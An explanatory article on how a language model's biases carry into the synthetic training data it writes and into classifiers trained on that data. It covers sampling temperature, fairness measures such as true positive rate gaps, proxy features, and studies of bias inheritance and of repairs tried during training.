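# How a language model's biases pass into synthetic training data and the classifiers trained on it, and what prompting can fix

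## How language models are used to make training data

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, abusive or harmless, positive or negative. It learns from labelled examples, which are texts paired with the right class. For a long time, people wrote the texts in ordinary life, as reviews, posts or letters, and annotators read and labelled them. Developers now often have a large language model write the texts, label them, or both. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the model that learns from them is called the downstream classifier. The examples are called synthetic data, as opposed to human data, which people wrote or which records real events.

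### Why people generate training data

The most obvious reason to make training data with a language model is cost. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for 3,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Human annotators would charge $221 to $300 for the labels and take about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced the same number of examples for $14.37 in 46 minutes. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on human-curated data.

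A large model could sort the texts itself, but running it on every post is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, a 2026 comparison across 11 languages and four tasks, found that small models trained on synthetic data were also often more accurate than the large model that wrote it. Li and colleagues got a more mixed result with GPT-3.5 as the generator. Their small classifier beat it on two of six tasks and did worse on the other four.

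Some classes are also too rare or too new for annotators to gather enough examples. Kath and colleagues observe that human moderators cannot label fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. They describe a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign statements, balanced across demographic groups, that researchers generated with GPT-3. Training on it improved classifiers most at detecting implied toxicity.

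Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data, since a hospital or a bank may be unable to share its real records. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidentiality among the advantages of synthetic data, which it describes as keeping the statistical properties of a real dataset without the personal details. However, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a generator can memorise passages of its training data and reproduce them, so synthetic data doesn't always keep personal details out.

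Specialists treat using language models to make training data as routine, though firm counts of how many developers do it are hard to find. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, call synthetic data a key part of building datasets. Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Invent a Dataset*, say that having no data at all is the most common situation practitioners face, though their company offers a tool for that situation. They add that many practitioners appear to train on the output of proprietary models even where the terms of service forbid it.

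### From the prompt to the tested classifier

Suppose a housing association wants to sort tenants' repair requests into "urgent" (someone comes the same day) and "routine" (the job goes on a waiting list), but has kept few old messages. Its developer defines the two classes, then writes a prompt for each, such as "Write a message in which a tenant reports an urgent repair". This is a class-conditional prompt because it specifies only the class. An attributed prompt would also specify features such as message length or building type, with values chosen at random for each example.

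Next the developer samples texts. The generator builds a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score s for every candidate token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how evenly the probability spreads:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

When the sampling temperature τ is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same message each time. A higher τ produces more varied messages, including some that don't fit the requested class.

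Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, measured this trade-off on film reviews with other sampling rules. When the generator always chose the most likely next token, the reviews overlapped heavily, but a checking model trained on human data agreed with the intended label 99.67% of the time. When the generator drew from a wider set of likely tokens, the reviews were more varied than human ones, and agreement fell to 82.53%. Despite its noisier labels, the more varied set produced a classifier with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the other set, but this advantage disappeared on a question-answering task.

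Newer models still repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues sent 2026 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same request for one medical question and answer many times. Diversity fell almost to zero. Asking for many examples in a single request worked better.

In the housing example, each message takes the label of the prompt that produced it. Nobody has checked the messages at this point, so the developer filters them, usually to remove duplicates, malformed texts and identical texts with conflicting labels. Lago and colleagues also removed near-duplicates. They estimated what fraction of their combined content two texts share, and set the limit at 0.4. They used the same test to compare the generated texts with the human dataset and catch any that the generator had nearly copied.

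Filters can change the mix of texts in a dataset as well as remove bad ones. One early method generates several times more texts than it needs and keeps those to which the generator assigned the highest average probability. This rule favours typical texts, so one about a burst pipe is more likely to be kept than one about a broken stairlift.

The developer then trains the downstream classifier on what remains and tests it on human data, here a few hundred real requests that staff have labelled by hand. Li et al. and Lago et al. both tested on the original human datasets for their tasks. If the test messages were also synthetic, they would share the generator's patterns with the training messages, and a classifier that had learned those patterns instead of the task would score well.

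### Who writes the text and who assigns the label

In the housing example, the generator writes a text for a given label. Two methods from early 2022 established this approach. In ZeroGen, Ye and colleagues picked each label at random, with every class equally likely, put it into a prompt, and trained a small classifier on the resulting texts. SuperGen, which Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022) presented in *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, was similar but added the probability filter just described.

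A developer who has plenty of unlabelled human texts can use a language model just to label them. Kath and colleagues report a project in which three models voted on each label, producing 48,330 media-bias labels. Classifiers trained on these labels came close to or beat classifiers trained on experts' labels. Such results have made the approach popular, but not everyone checks the labels before using them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models for annotation in computational social science and found that a large fraction recommended it without rigorous validation.

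When a language model labels texts that people wrote, the mix of groups and topics comes from the collection, and the model adds bias through its labelling errors. These errors can favour one class over another. According to Kath and colleagues, models tuned mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, tend to miss abuse, while models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, tend to label too many texts as abusive. This does not by itself show that one group of writers fares worse than another.

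The generator can also extend a human dataset. The World Bank does this to train models that spot references to datasets in research literature, because even large annotation efforts miss many rare forms of reference. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) describes how this works in practice: each round of generation combined examples from a manually annotated collection with instructions on the type of reference, the topic and sometimes the country or year. (A sample placed in the prompt for the generator to imitate is an in-context example.)

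Some projects mix these arrangements. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) combines real documents, whose labels a language model refined, with passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch. An automatic check discards any passage that does not contain the requested dataset name word for word.

### Text first or label first

The order in which the developer asks for a text and its class also matters. If the developer asks for a repair request and then for its class, the generator will usually produce one of the most common kinds of request, such as a dripping tap or a sticking door, so the dataset will have too many "routine" examples and too few "urgent" ones.

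*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to generate a large collection of tasks with worked examples. When GPT-3 wrote the input before the label for the task of detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, which left few examples of errors. *Self-Instruct* therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first listed the possible labels and then wrote an input for each one.

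Fixing the label first lets the developer set the class proportions, which is an advantage but requires care. An even split may suit training, but it does not reflect the association's inbox if only one real request in ten is urgent. The text may also fail to match its label, as the ZeroGen figures show. Classes of equal size can still be unbalanced internally, since five hundred urgent and five hundred routine messages can all be written in the voice of the same sort of tenant.

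### Four kinds of bias in a dataset

A dataset is skewed only relative to a stated target. Suppose half the generated messages come from tenants over 65. That share is far too high if the target is to match the association's actual tenants, a fifth of whom are over 65, but it is right if the target is equal numbers from two age groups. Developers sometimes depart from real proportions on purpose. *Extracting Dataset Mentions* used synthetic passages to add underrepresented cases, so judging those passages by their likeness to the original documents would penalize an intended difference.

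With a target in place, four kinds of bias can be told apart:

- *Representation skew* means that some groups, places or topics appear too often or too rarely. For example, tenants who write English as a second language send a third of the real requests but appear in only 2% of the generated ones.
- *Association skew* ties a group to a class, role or trait more strongly than the target data do. The generator might produce the right number of older tenants and give nearly all of them routine problems.
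- An *annotation artefact* is a superficial cue that gives away the label without the task being solved. Li and colleagues found that words such as "only" and "not" in generated yes-or-no questions often hinted that the answer was "False", so a classifier could skip the passage it was supposed to read.
- *Label errors that differ by group* are wrong labels that fall more heavily on some people than on others. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, give the example of a slangy greeting that humans rated inoffensive and a GPT model rated possibly offensive; the error becomes a group bias if one group uses such slang more.

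An artefact can be a style of writing as well as a single word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for requests to AI systems, warns that generated requests tend to be uniform in grammar, overly explicit and unlike real requests. A classifier trained on them can learn the generator's style instead of the safety policy.

### Two measures of unfairness in a classifier

Das and colleagues separate first-order effects, the differences between synthetic and human data, from second-order effects, which appear in models trained on the synthetic data. The four kinds of bias above are properties of the dataset. Checking whether they have reached the classifier requires comparing its decisions across groups, and two measures are common.

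The true positive rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier recognises true members of a class. *Bias in Bios* (2019) used it to compare how well a classifier recognised women's and men's occupations from their biographies. In the notation of *What's in a Name?* (2019), Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and G the person's group. For a group g, a comparison group g′ and a class c:

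TPR(g, c) = P(Ŷ = c | G = g, Y = c)

Gap(g, c) = TPR(g, c) − TPR(g′, c)

Because many classes produce many gaps, *What's in a Name?* combines them into one number, the square root of the average squared gap. It also reports the largest gap to show the worst case.

The statistical parity difference ignores the true class. It is the difference between two groups in how often they receive the favourable label:

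SPD = P(Ŷ = favourable | G = g) − P(Ŷ = favourable | G = g′)

For the housing association the favourable label is "urgent", since it brings help the same day. Imagine that a test on 300 real requests gives these results:

| | Second-language writers | First-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 200 |
| Truly urgent | 40 | 80 |
| Truly urgent and marked urgent | 28 | 72 |
| All marked urgent, rightly or wrongly | 30 | 80 |

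The classifier recognises 28 of 40 urgent requests from second-language writers (70%) and 72 of 80 from first-language writers (90%), a true positive rate gap of −20 percentage points. It marks 30% of all requests from second-language writers as urgent and 40% of those from first-language writers, a statistical parity difference of −10 percentage points.

A classifier can have a statistical parity difference of zero and still have a true positive rate gap. If the classifier also marked ten more routine requests from second-language writers as urgent, it would mark 40% of each group's requests as urgent, and the statistical parity difference would be zero. The true positive rate gap would still be −20 points, and 12 of the 40 second-language writers with an urgent problem would still be on the waiting list.

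## How a skew in the generator becomes an error in the classifier

In the housing example, the classifier missed 12 of 40 urgent requests from second-language writers, although it wasn't given the writers' identities. A classifier learns to use any feature of its training texts that helps predict the label, and a writer's background leaves traces in the text. If those traces appear more often with one label than another in the generator's output, the classifier will use them.

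### What the classifier fits

A generated dataset has a joint distribution, which is a frequency for every combination of text x, group g and label y. It has three factors:

P(x, g, y) = P(y) × P(g | y) × P(x | g, y)

P(y) is the share of each class, which the developer sets. P(g | y) is the mix of groups within a class. P(x | g, y) describes the content and wording of texts for a given group and class. A class-conditional prompt leaves the last two to the generator.

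Training moves the classifier's predictions towards P(y | x), the probability of each label given the text, in the training data. That data rarely has a separate column for demographic group, but names, pronouns, places and turns of phrase reveal it. When "she" is more common in one class than in another, using "she" to predict the label lowers the training error. This happens even if the pattern doesn't hold in the real world, because the classifier is trained only on the generated texts.

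### An invented example: nurses and surgeons

In a fictional example, a developer wants to sort professional biographies into "nurse" and "surgeon" and has a generator write 500 of each. The pronoun is "she" in 95% of the nurses' biographies and 10% of the surgeons', so a biography in this set that uses "she" is 9.5 times as likely to be a nurse's as a surgeon's.

The developer then runs the classifier on the biography of a real surgeon, a woman. Everything in it apart from the pronoun favours "surgeon" by 5 to 1. If the classifier treats the pronoun and the rest of the text as independent evidence, it multiplies the two:

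odds of "nurse" to "surgeon" = 9.5 × 1/5 = 1.9

The classifier labels her a nurse. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 25% of surgeons in human-written biographies are "she". A classifier trained on those biographies would count the pronoun as evidence for nurse at only 3.6 to 1. The odds of nurse to surgeon would then be 3.6 × 1/5 = 0.72, so it would label her a surgeon.

The classifier correctly labels a man with the same biography. In the generated data, "he" favours "surgeon" by 90 to 5, or 18 to 1, which adds to the evidence for the right answer. But the classifier mislabels a man who works as a nurse unless the rest of his biography favours "nurse" by more than 18 to 1.

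The extra errors fall on women surgeons whose biographies, pronouns aside, favour "surgeon" by between 3.6 and 9.5 to 1. At 20 to 1, the classifier trained on synthetic data still labels a woman correctly despite the pronoun, and at 2 to 1 even the one trained on human data mislabels her. The same skew may therefore cause few extra errors on detailed biographies and many on short or vague ones.

A neural classifier doesn't multiply independent cues this neatly, but the same pattern appears with real data. In the human-written biographies of *Bias in Bios*, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set were women. A simple classifier that used only the presence or absence of each word recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. The mistakes were less stark than in the invented example. Among the women it classified correctly only after "she" was changed to "he", "professor"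 and "physician" were more common wrong answers than "nurse". Human-written data can therefore produce this error on its own, and a generator that exaggerates the imbalance makes it worse.

### Why proxies survive the fix

The obvious repair is for the developer to swap pronouns in the finished biographies until half of those in each class use "she". The pronoun is then no longer evidence for either class, and the classifier labels the woman surgeon correctly.

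But suppose the generator also described 30% of the nurses and 5% of the surgeons as a "mother of two" or something similar. Swapping pronouns leaves those words where they were, and "mother" still favours "nurse" by 6 to 1. If the surgeon's biography mentions that she is a mother, the error returns:

| Training data | Weight of "she" towards "nurse" | Weight of "mother" towards "nurse" | Rest of the text | Odds of "nurse" to "surgeon" | Label |
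|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 9.5 | not in her biography | 1/5 | 1.9 | Nurse |
| Human | 3.6 | not in her biography | 1/5 | 0.72 | Surgeon |
| Generated, pronoun balanced | 1 | not in her biography | 1/5 | 0.2 | Surgeon |
| Generated, pronoun balanced | 1 | 6 | 1/5 | 1.2 | Nurse |

Here "mother" is a proxy, a feature that still indicates the group after the obvious marker is removed. Generating new biographies of women surgeons, instead of editing the old ones, would help only if the new biographies mentioned motherhood about as often as those of women nurses do.

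*Bias in Bios* tested the same kind of repair by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps between men and women shrank but did not close. A second classifier could still predict the person's gender from the remaining text 68.2% of the time, on a sample where chance was 50%. The most consistent clues were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and the occupation classifier gave more weight to "women" once the pronouns were gone. Too many words correlated with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

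But a proxy does not always cause harm. The classifier also attended to "women" in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well, so a developer who finds a proxy still has to check whether it changes the classifier's errors.

### Thin coverage, uniform phrasing and wrong labels

A generator can disadvantage a group without tying it to any class, because a classifier has few examples to learn from if the group hardly appears in the data. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had ChatGPT write news stories from class-conditional prompts and estimated where each was set. North America accounted for 68.01% and Africa for 0.69%. In a dataset of about 9,000 stories on 26 topics, that is about 62 stories set in Africa, or two or three per topic.

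A classifier could get all 62 wrong and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy, so training does little to correct those errors. Having so few examples also creates accidental associations. If six of the African stories happen to be about one topic and none about another, the classifier treats African place names as evidence for the first topic.

Generated data can also underrepresent groups of people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Black workers' share of the profiles was on average nine percentage points lower than in official labour statistics, which left them nearly absent from many occupations. Fewer than 1% of the profiles described someone of more than one race, although, judging by labour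 statistics, about a third of cooks are.

A group can also appear often enough but always in the same words. The classifier then learns the generator's stock phrases for that group, and real texts worded differently don't resemble its training data. The stock phrases can also become annotation artefacts. Yu and colleagues found that the generated data had a much smaller vocabulary than the human data.

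The narrowing can differ by group. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with a released version from each training stage. They compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 after the first stage of post-training and not statistically significant after the later stages. A classifier trained on such stories would have a wider range of examples of men than of women, which should make it worse at recognising unusual women, though this is an inference from the stories.

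Wrong labels do most damage when they cluster. If a language model mislabels 20% of real repair requests at random, most labels in any set of similar requests are still right, and with enough examples the classifier can learn the correct rule. But if the model is usually accurate and labels urgent requests as routine 60% of the time when the writer apologises ("sorry to trouble you, there is water coming through the ceiling"), most labels for these requests are wrong. The classifier then learns to treat them as routine, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. If second-language writers apologise more, they wait longer for repairs.

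### Why the most likely text overstates a tendency

A model that gives "she" a probability of 66% is leaning towards women. If the developer always takes the most likely token, that lean becomes 100%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this in ordinary language models, because it draws exactly from the model's own probabilities, as Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Gets Unmasked?* At other temperatures, the odds between two tokens change to the power 1/τ:

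odds at temperature τ = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/τ)

Suppose the invented generator settles each worker's gender at a single token. The temperature then has a large effect on the data:

| Temperature | "She" among nurses | "She" among surgeons | Weight of "she" towards "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 1.2% | 82 to 1 |
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 19% | 4.7 to 1 |

Many developers also cut off unlikely tokens, commonly with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, that set contains only "she" for nurses and only "he" for surgeons. Every generated nurse is then a woman and every surgeon a man, even at a temperature of 1, so the pronoun separates the classes perfectly.

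Raising the temperature weakens a preference but never reverses it, since odds above 1 shrink towards 1 but stay above it. It also can't restore an option to which the model gives almost no probability. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, asked repeatedly for a digit, still gave its most common answer, 7, about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, the highest tested.

Temperature acts on every token, including those that keep a sentence grammatical. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that GPT-4's answers became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4. At that temperature, their word sequences were more varied than those in human answers, but the answers were still less diverse on three other measures. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used a much smaller model to generate biographies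 from the opening words of human ones. Low temperatures narrowed the vocabulary. At 0.9 its variety was close to that of human text, and at 1.2 it was greater, but the biographies were less similar in meaning to human text.

Many current models are already so skewed at default settings that temperature can change little. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, at those settings, the more common gender made up 100% of profiles in the median occupation for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. Post-training may be part of the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), only one of the OLMo versions tested, an early post-training stage, wrote appreciably more varied stories as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Removing the randomness can also make little difference. When Che and colleagues switched a Qwen model from sampling to always taking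 the most likely token, the share of women in its stories about 60 occupations rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. That average can hide opposite changes in different occupations, but it shows that a model can be strongly skewed before the sampling settings add to the skew.

The skew does not always follow the stereotype. In 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender in the generated profiles was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23% of US chefs but were 59% to 100% of the generated ones. A classifier relies on differences between classes. If a generator makes both nurses and doctors 95% women, "she" does not help tell them apart and gets no weight, even though the share of women among the doctors is far above the real one. The risk in that case is that both classes contain too few examples of men.

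In diffusion language models, the sampling procedure can add a skew of its own. These models begin with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, so the procedure also chooses which blanks to fill first. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a woman as the main character in stories about a manager, yet its default procedure produced a woman in only 21% of them. Che and colleagues trace this gap to two features of the procedure. It tends to reject less likely words even after drawing them, and it fills in the most predictable blanks first, which tilts the surrounding text towards men. Raising the temperature did little to reduce the gap.

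### When a skew does not carry over

A classifier gives no weight to a skewed feature that is equally common in every class. Suppose 90% of the generated repair requests come from flats and 10% from houses, among urgent and routine requests alike. Building type then doesn't help predict urgency, and the only risk is that the classifier sees too few requests from houses. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found harm on tasks directly related to the bias in the generated data.

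Human data can also outweigh the skew. If the developer of the nurse and surgeon classifier mixes generated and human biographies, the pronoun's weight depends on the synthetic share, the fraction of the training set that the generator wrote. At a synthetic share of 50%, "she" appears in 92.5% of nurses' biographies and 17.5% of surgeons', so the pronoun favors nurse by 5.3 to 1. That still outweighs the 5 to 1 evidence for surgeon in the woman surgeon's biography. At 40%, the pronoun favors nurse by only 4.8 to 1, and the classifier labels her correctly. The threshold for this biography is about 44%, and it would differ for others.

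A developer may instead use human data later, to further train a model that has already learned from other text. Researchers have disagreed for several years about how much of the earlier bias survives.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Before developers used large language models to write training data, they usually built a text classifier by taking a model pre-trained on web text and books and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on labelled examples. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes from pre-training persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished classifier. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning the model RoBERTa on two tasks, naming a person's occupation from a biography and spotting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

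Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the model's word representations, applied an algorithm that removes gender associations, or skipped pre-training. These changes hardly affected the finished classifier's bias. Even with the gender associations reduced, it was 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". In the toxicity task, some changes modestly reduced bias in the typical case, but the worst biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink.

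The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. However, when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns, the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). Balancing left the rest of each biography unchanged, which fits the account of proxies above. In the toxicity task, deleting every mention of an identity term helped only if the model had no pre-training. The pre-trained model already had associations from pre-training, and it labelled the single-word text "gay" as toxic.

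The study covered two English classification tasks, and prejudice among the people who labelled the test data could have distorted its measurements. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had also reported contrary evidence that a reduction in bias from an extra round of training could carry over to later tasks.

The main later reply, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), concerns prompting. It objects that earlier studies mostly tested fine-tuning in an older type of model and often measured bias differently before and after. It applies one measure throughout to four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and the measure was how far their choice of each occupation depended on the pronoun's gender. Bias before and after prompting correlated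 at 0.94 or more. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or more when the number and make-up of the examples in the prompt varied, though some of these changes reduced the size of the bias. The study shows correlation and makes no claim about cause. A strong correlation is also less surprising here than after fine-tuning, because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

These findings can be reconciled for synthetic data. Sivakumar and colleagues give reason to expect that the generator's associations will persist when a developer prompts it. The texts it writes then become the fine-tuning data for the downstream classifier, which is where Steed and colleagues found most of the bias. Their results therefore give no reason to worry less about generated data. They suggest that a developer who has to choose should spend more effort on the dataset than on finding a less biased model to fine-tune.

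### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All these routes depend on something in the generated text that a reader could in principle find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can also pick up a trait, such as a preference for owls, from another model's output that never mentions it, when both models share the same base. The effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the training method and context, and that it vanished when training updated all of the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different model families, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary language did carry a trait across model designs. These findings don't establish that a small classifier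 of another design would pick up a generator's biases from unrelated text.

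## Experiments that train models on biased synthetic data

Few studies train a model on generated data and compare its decisions across groups, which could show whether a classifier picks up its generator's biases. Most that do either prompt the generator with stated identities or train a language model on its own output, and developers of small classifiers usually do neither.

### A study of bias inheritance

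Li and colleagues call it bias inheritance when a model fine-tuned on generated data takes on the biases in that data or strengthens its own. In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote the synthetic examples. The researchers mixed these with human data so that 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the mixture was synthetic, then fine-tuned the same model on it.

For gender bias, the human data were 600 biographies from *Bias in Bios* for each of six professions (architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer), half about women and half about men. The training set stayed at 3,600 biographies, so a higher synthetic share meant fewer human ones.

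Six of the prompts deliberately included identities. Three asked for a biography of one person, and the other three described two people in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". In each set of three, one prompt stated a gender, one added age and culture, and one gave only a name, such as María or João. None of the prompts asked for stereotypes, so any in the text came from Llama. A developer who wanted more women in a dataset might well use the simplest prompt, such as a request for a biography of a female professor.

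A seventh, neutral prompt named only the profession. It is a class-conditional prompt and so the closest to ordinary practice.

The researchers gave each fine-tuned model three tasks. The first was to name the profession in each of 1,800 human biographies, half of them about women. The second was to recommend a salary for the person in a biography. The third was to choose one of eight equally qualified candidates for a job, given only their names. The names were a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish).

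### Lower accuracy for women, but a narrower gap

In the profession task, adding synthetic biographies raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, whatever the prompt or the share of synthetic data. Li and colleagues' plots suggest that this narrowed the gap, because women started ahead. Accuracy ranged from roughly 84.5% to 87% for women and from roughly 80% to 82% for men. The paper, however, describes the gap as widening.

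The test set had equal numbers of men and women in every profession, so the difference in accuracy between them is also the average true positive rate gap. The model became fairer by that measure, even though it classified fewer women correctly. A developer who records only the gap would count this as an improvement, which is a good reason to record each group's rate as well.

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell for women because men dominate the text on which Llama was pre-trained. A shortage of women in the generated data can't explain the drop under the neutral prompt, because with that prompt Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect. The loss of human examples and the wording of the generated ones may each have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

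The salary gap widened as the model trained on synthetic biographies. Recommended salaries rose for both genders, but more for men, who already had the higher figures (roughly $115,000 to $135,000, compared with $100,000 to $115,000 for women). The one exception was the prompt that compared two people by name alone.

In the hiring task, the fine-tuned model chose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities, so leaving identities out of the prompt did not prevent them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the uneven gender mix that resulted.

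Across the gender tasks, the prompts that did the most harm were those that compared two people with stated identities and the one that gave a single person's name. The single-name result needs some caution because that prompt, as printed in the paper, does not mention a profession. Some of the biographies may therefore not have matched the profession they were meant to illustrate, and training on mismatched labels would do harm even without any stereotype.

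### Abuse detection after training on opinions

The human data for cultural bias were multiple-choice questions from international surveys on subjects such as politics and religion, with answers from people in different countries. Llama generated the synthetic data by answering the same questions while playing a person influenced by one of the four cultures, or by judging which of two people would agree more with a statement. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on 16 collections of posts, comments and messages, 16,980 texts in all.

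They divided the tests by how closely each task concerned bias and scored them with macro F1, which averages performance over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. On the less related tasks, such as detecting spam, vulgarity and hate speech, scores generally rose when 10% or 20% of the training data was synthetic. On tasks such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, scores fell even when the synthetic share was small, and kept falling as it grew. The changes in either direction were a few points.

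The finding that bias hurts most on tasks about bias is plausible, but it relies on a loose division of tasks into more and less related groups. The less related group included a Spanish dataset for identifying misogyny and another of hate speech against women and immigrants. Spanish was also the language in which scores on that group improved even at a 50% share.

The training data were opinions, not posts labelled as abusive or harmless. The experiment shows that a language model can become better or worse at detecting abuse after it learns a model's version of a culture's opinions. An abuse classifier trained on generated abuse could behave differently.

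### The direction depends on the model

Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They took 89,600 human biographies from seven professions, balanced by gender, and replaced half of them with synthetic ones. This time, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men less often with every prompt.

Before any training on synthetic data, GPT-4o-mini chose women about three-quarters of the time or more, so training on its own output strengthened an existing preference in hiring. The researchers suspect the preference came from post-training meant to make the model fairer, but they did not test this.

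Like Llama, four Qwen models from Alibaba had wider salary gaps and chose fewer women after fine-tuning. Larger Qwen models did no better than smaller ones, and their salary gaps generally widened more. A DeepSeek model of similar size to the largest Qwen moved in the opposite direction on both tasks. A developer who assumes that synthetic data will always favour men could therefore make the bias worse by correcting in the wrong direction.

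### Three repairs during training

Li and colleagues also tried to stop the bias at the training stage, after the generator had written the data. They tested three methods:

| Method | What it does | Where it worked best | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Puts a sentence before each synthetic text saying that it may contain bias | Naming professions; salaries with simpler kinds of bias | Hiring, beyond a modest gain at a 5% share; most cultural tasks |
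| Masking | Replaces names and cultural labels with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they" | Some cultural tasks at low synthetic shares | Usually the weakest on gender, especially at high shares |
| Alignment loss | Penalises the model when its internal representations of synthetic and human texts differ on average | Salaries and hiring, mostly at low shares | Some prompts at a 50% share; cultural data already close to the human data |

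The warning relies on the model's ability to recognise bias, and it can backfire. In one setting, with a 5% share of biographies comparing a man and a woman, Li and colleagues thought the warning might have drawn the model's attention to the contrast between the two groups.

Masking fails because the rest of the text still carries the association, which is also why deleting pronouns failed in *Bias in Bios*. When the researchers masked the training data for GPT-4o-mini, it chose more men and recommended higher salaries, but a gap between the genders remained.

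The alignment loss is more ambitious. A language model turns each example into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. If φ(x, y) is the embedding of a question x with its answer y, the method adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

L = ‖ average φ(x, y) over human examples − average φ(x, y) over synthetic examples ‖²

The penalty is zero when the two averages match, but two datasets can have the same average and very different associations. Suppose one number in the embedding records gender, and a dataset has as many nurses as surgeons. If every nurse is a woman and every surgeon a man, that number has the same average as it would if half the nurses and half the surgeons were women. The penalty on that number would be zero, and the association skew would remain. Other numbers in the embedding might record the combination of gender and profession, but the formula doesn't guarantee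 that.

All three methods recovered some of the accuracy lost for women in the profession task, but none worked across all tasks, prompts and proportions of synthetic data. None helped much on the abuse-detection tasks closest to bias when the synthetic data consisted of answers given in the role of a person from a stated culture. Li and colleagues conclude that fixes during fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases and that the generation step needs careful design.

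### Repeated rounds of training

Training on synthetic data once carries a limited risk, but if the trained model then writes the next dataset, each round can add to the bias of the one before. This can happen on purpose, when a company uses a model's output to improve that model, or by accident, when generated text reaches the web and later models train on it.

Li and colleagues ran five such rounds with Llama. In each, they combined 3,600 human biographies with an equal number of synthetic ones from the neutral prompt. Despite the human data, accuracy fell for both men and women, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women by a few thousand dollars at most, and Arabic candidates fared steadily worse in the hiring task.

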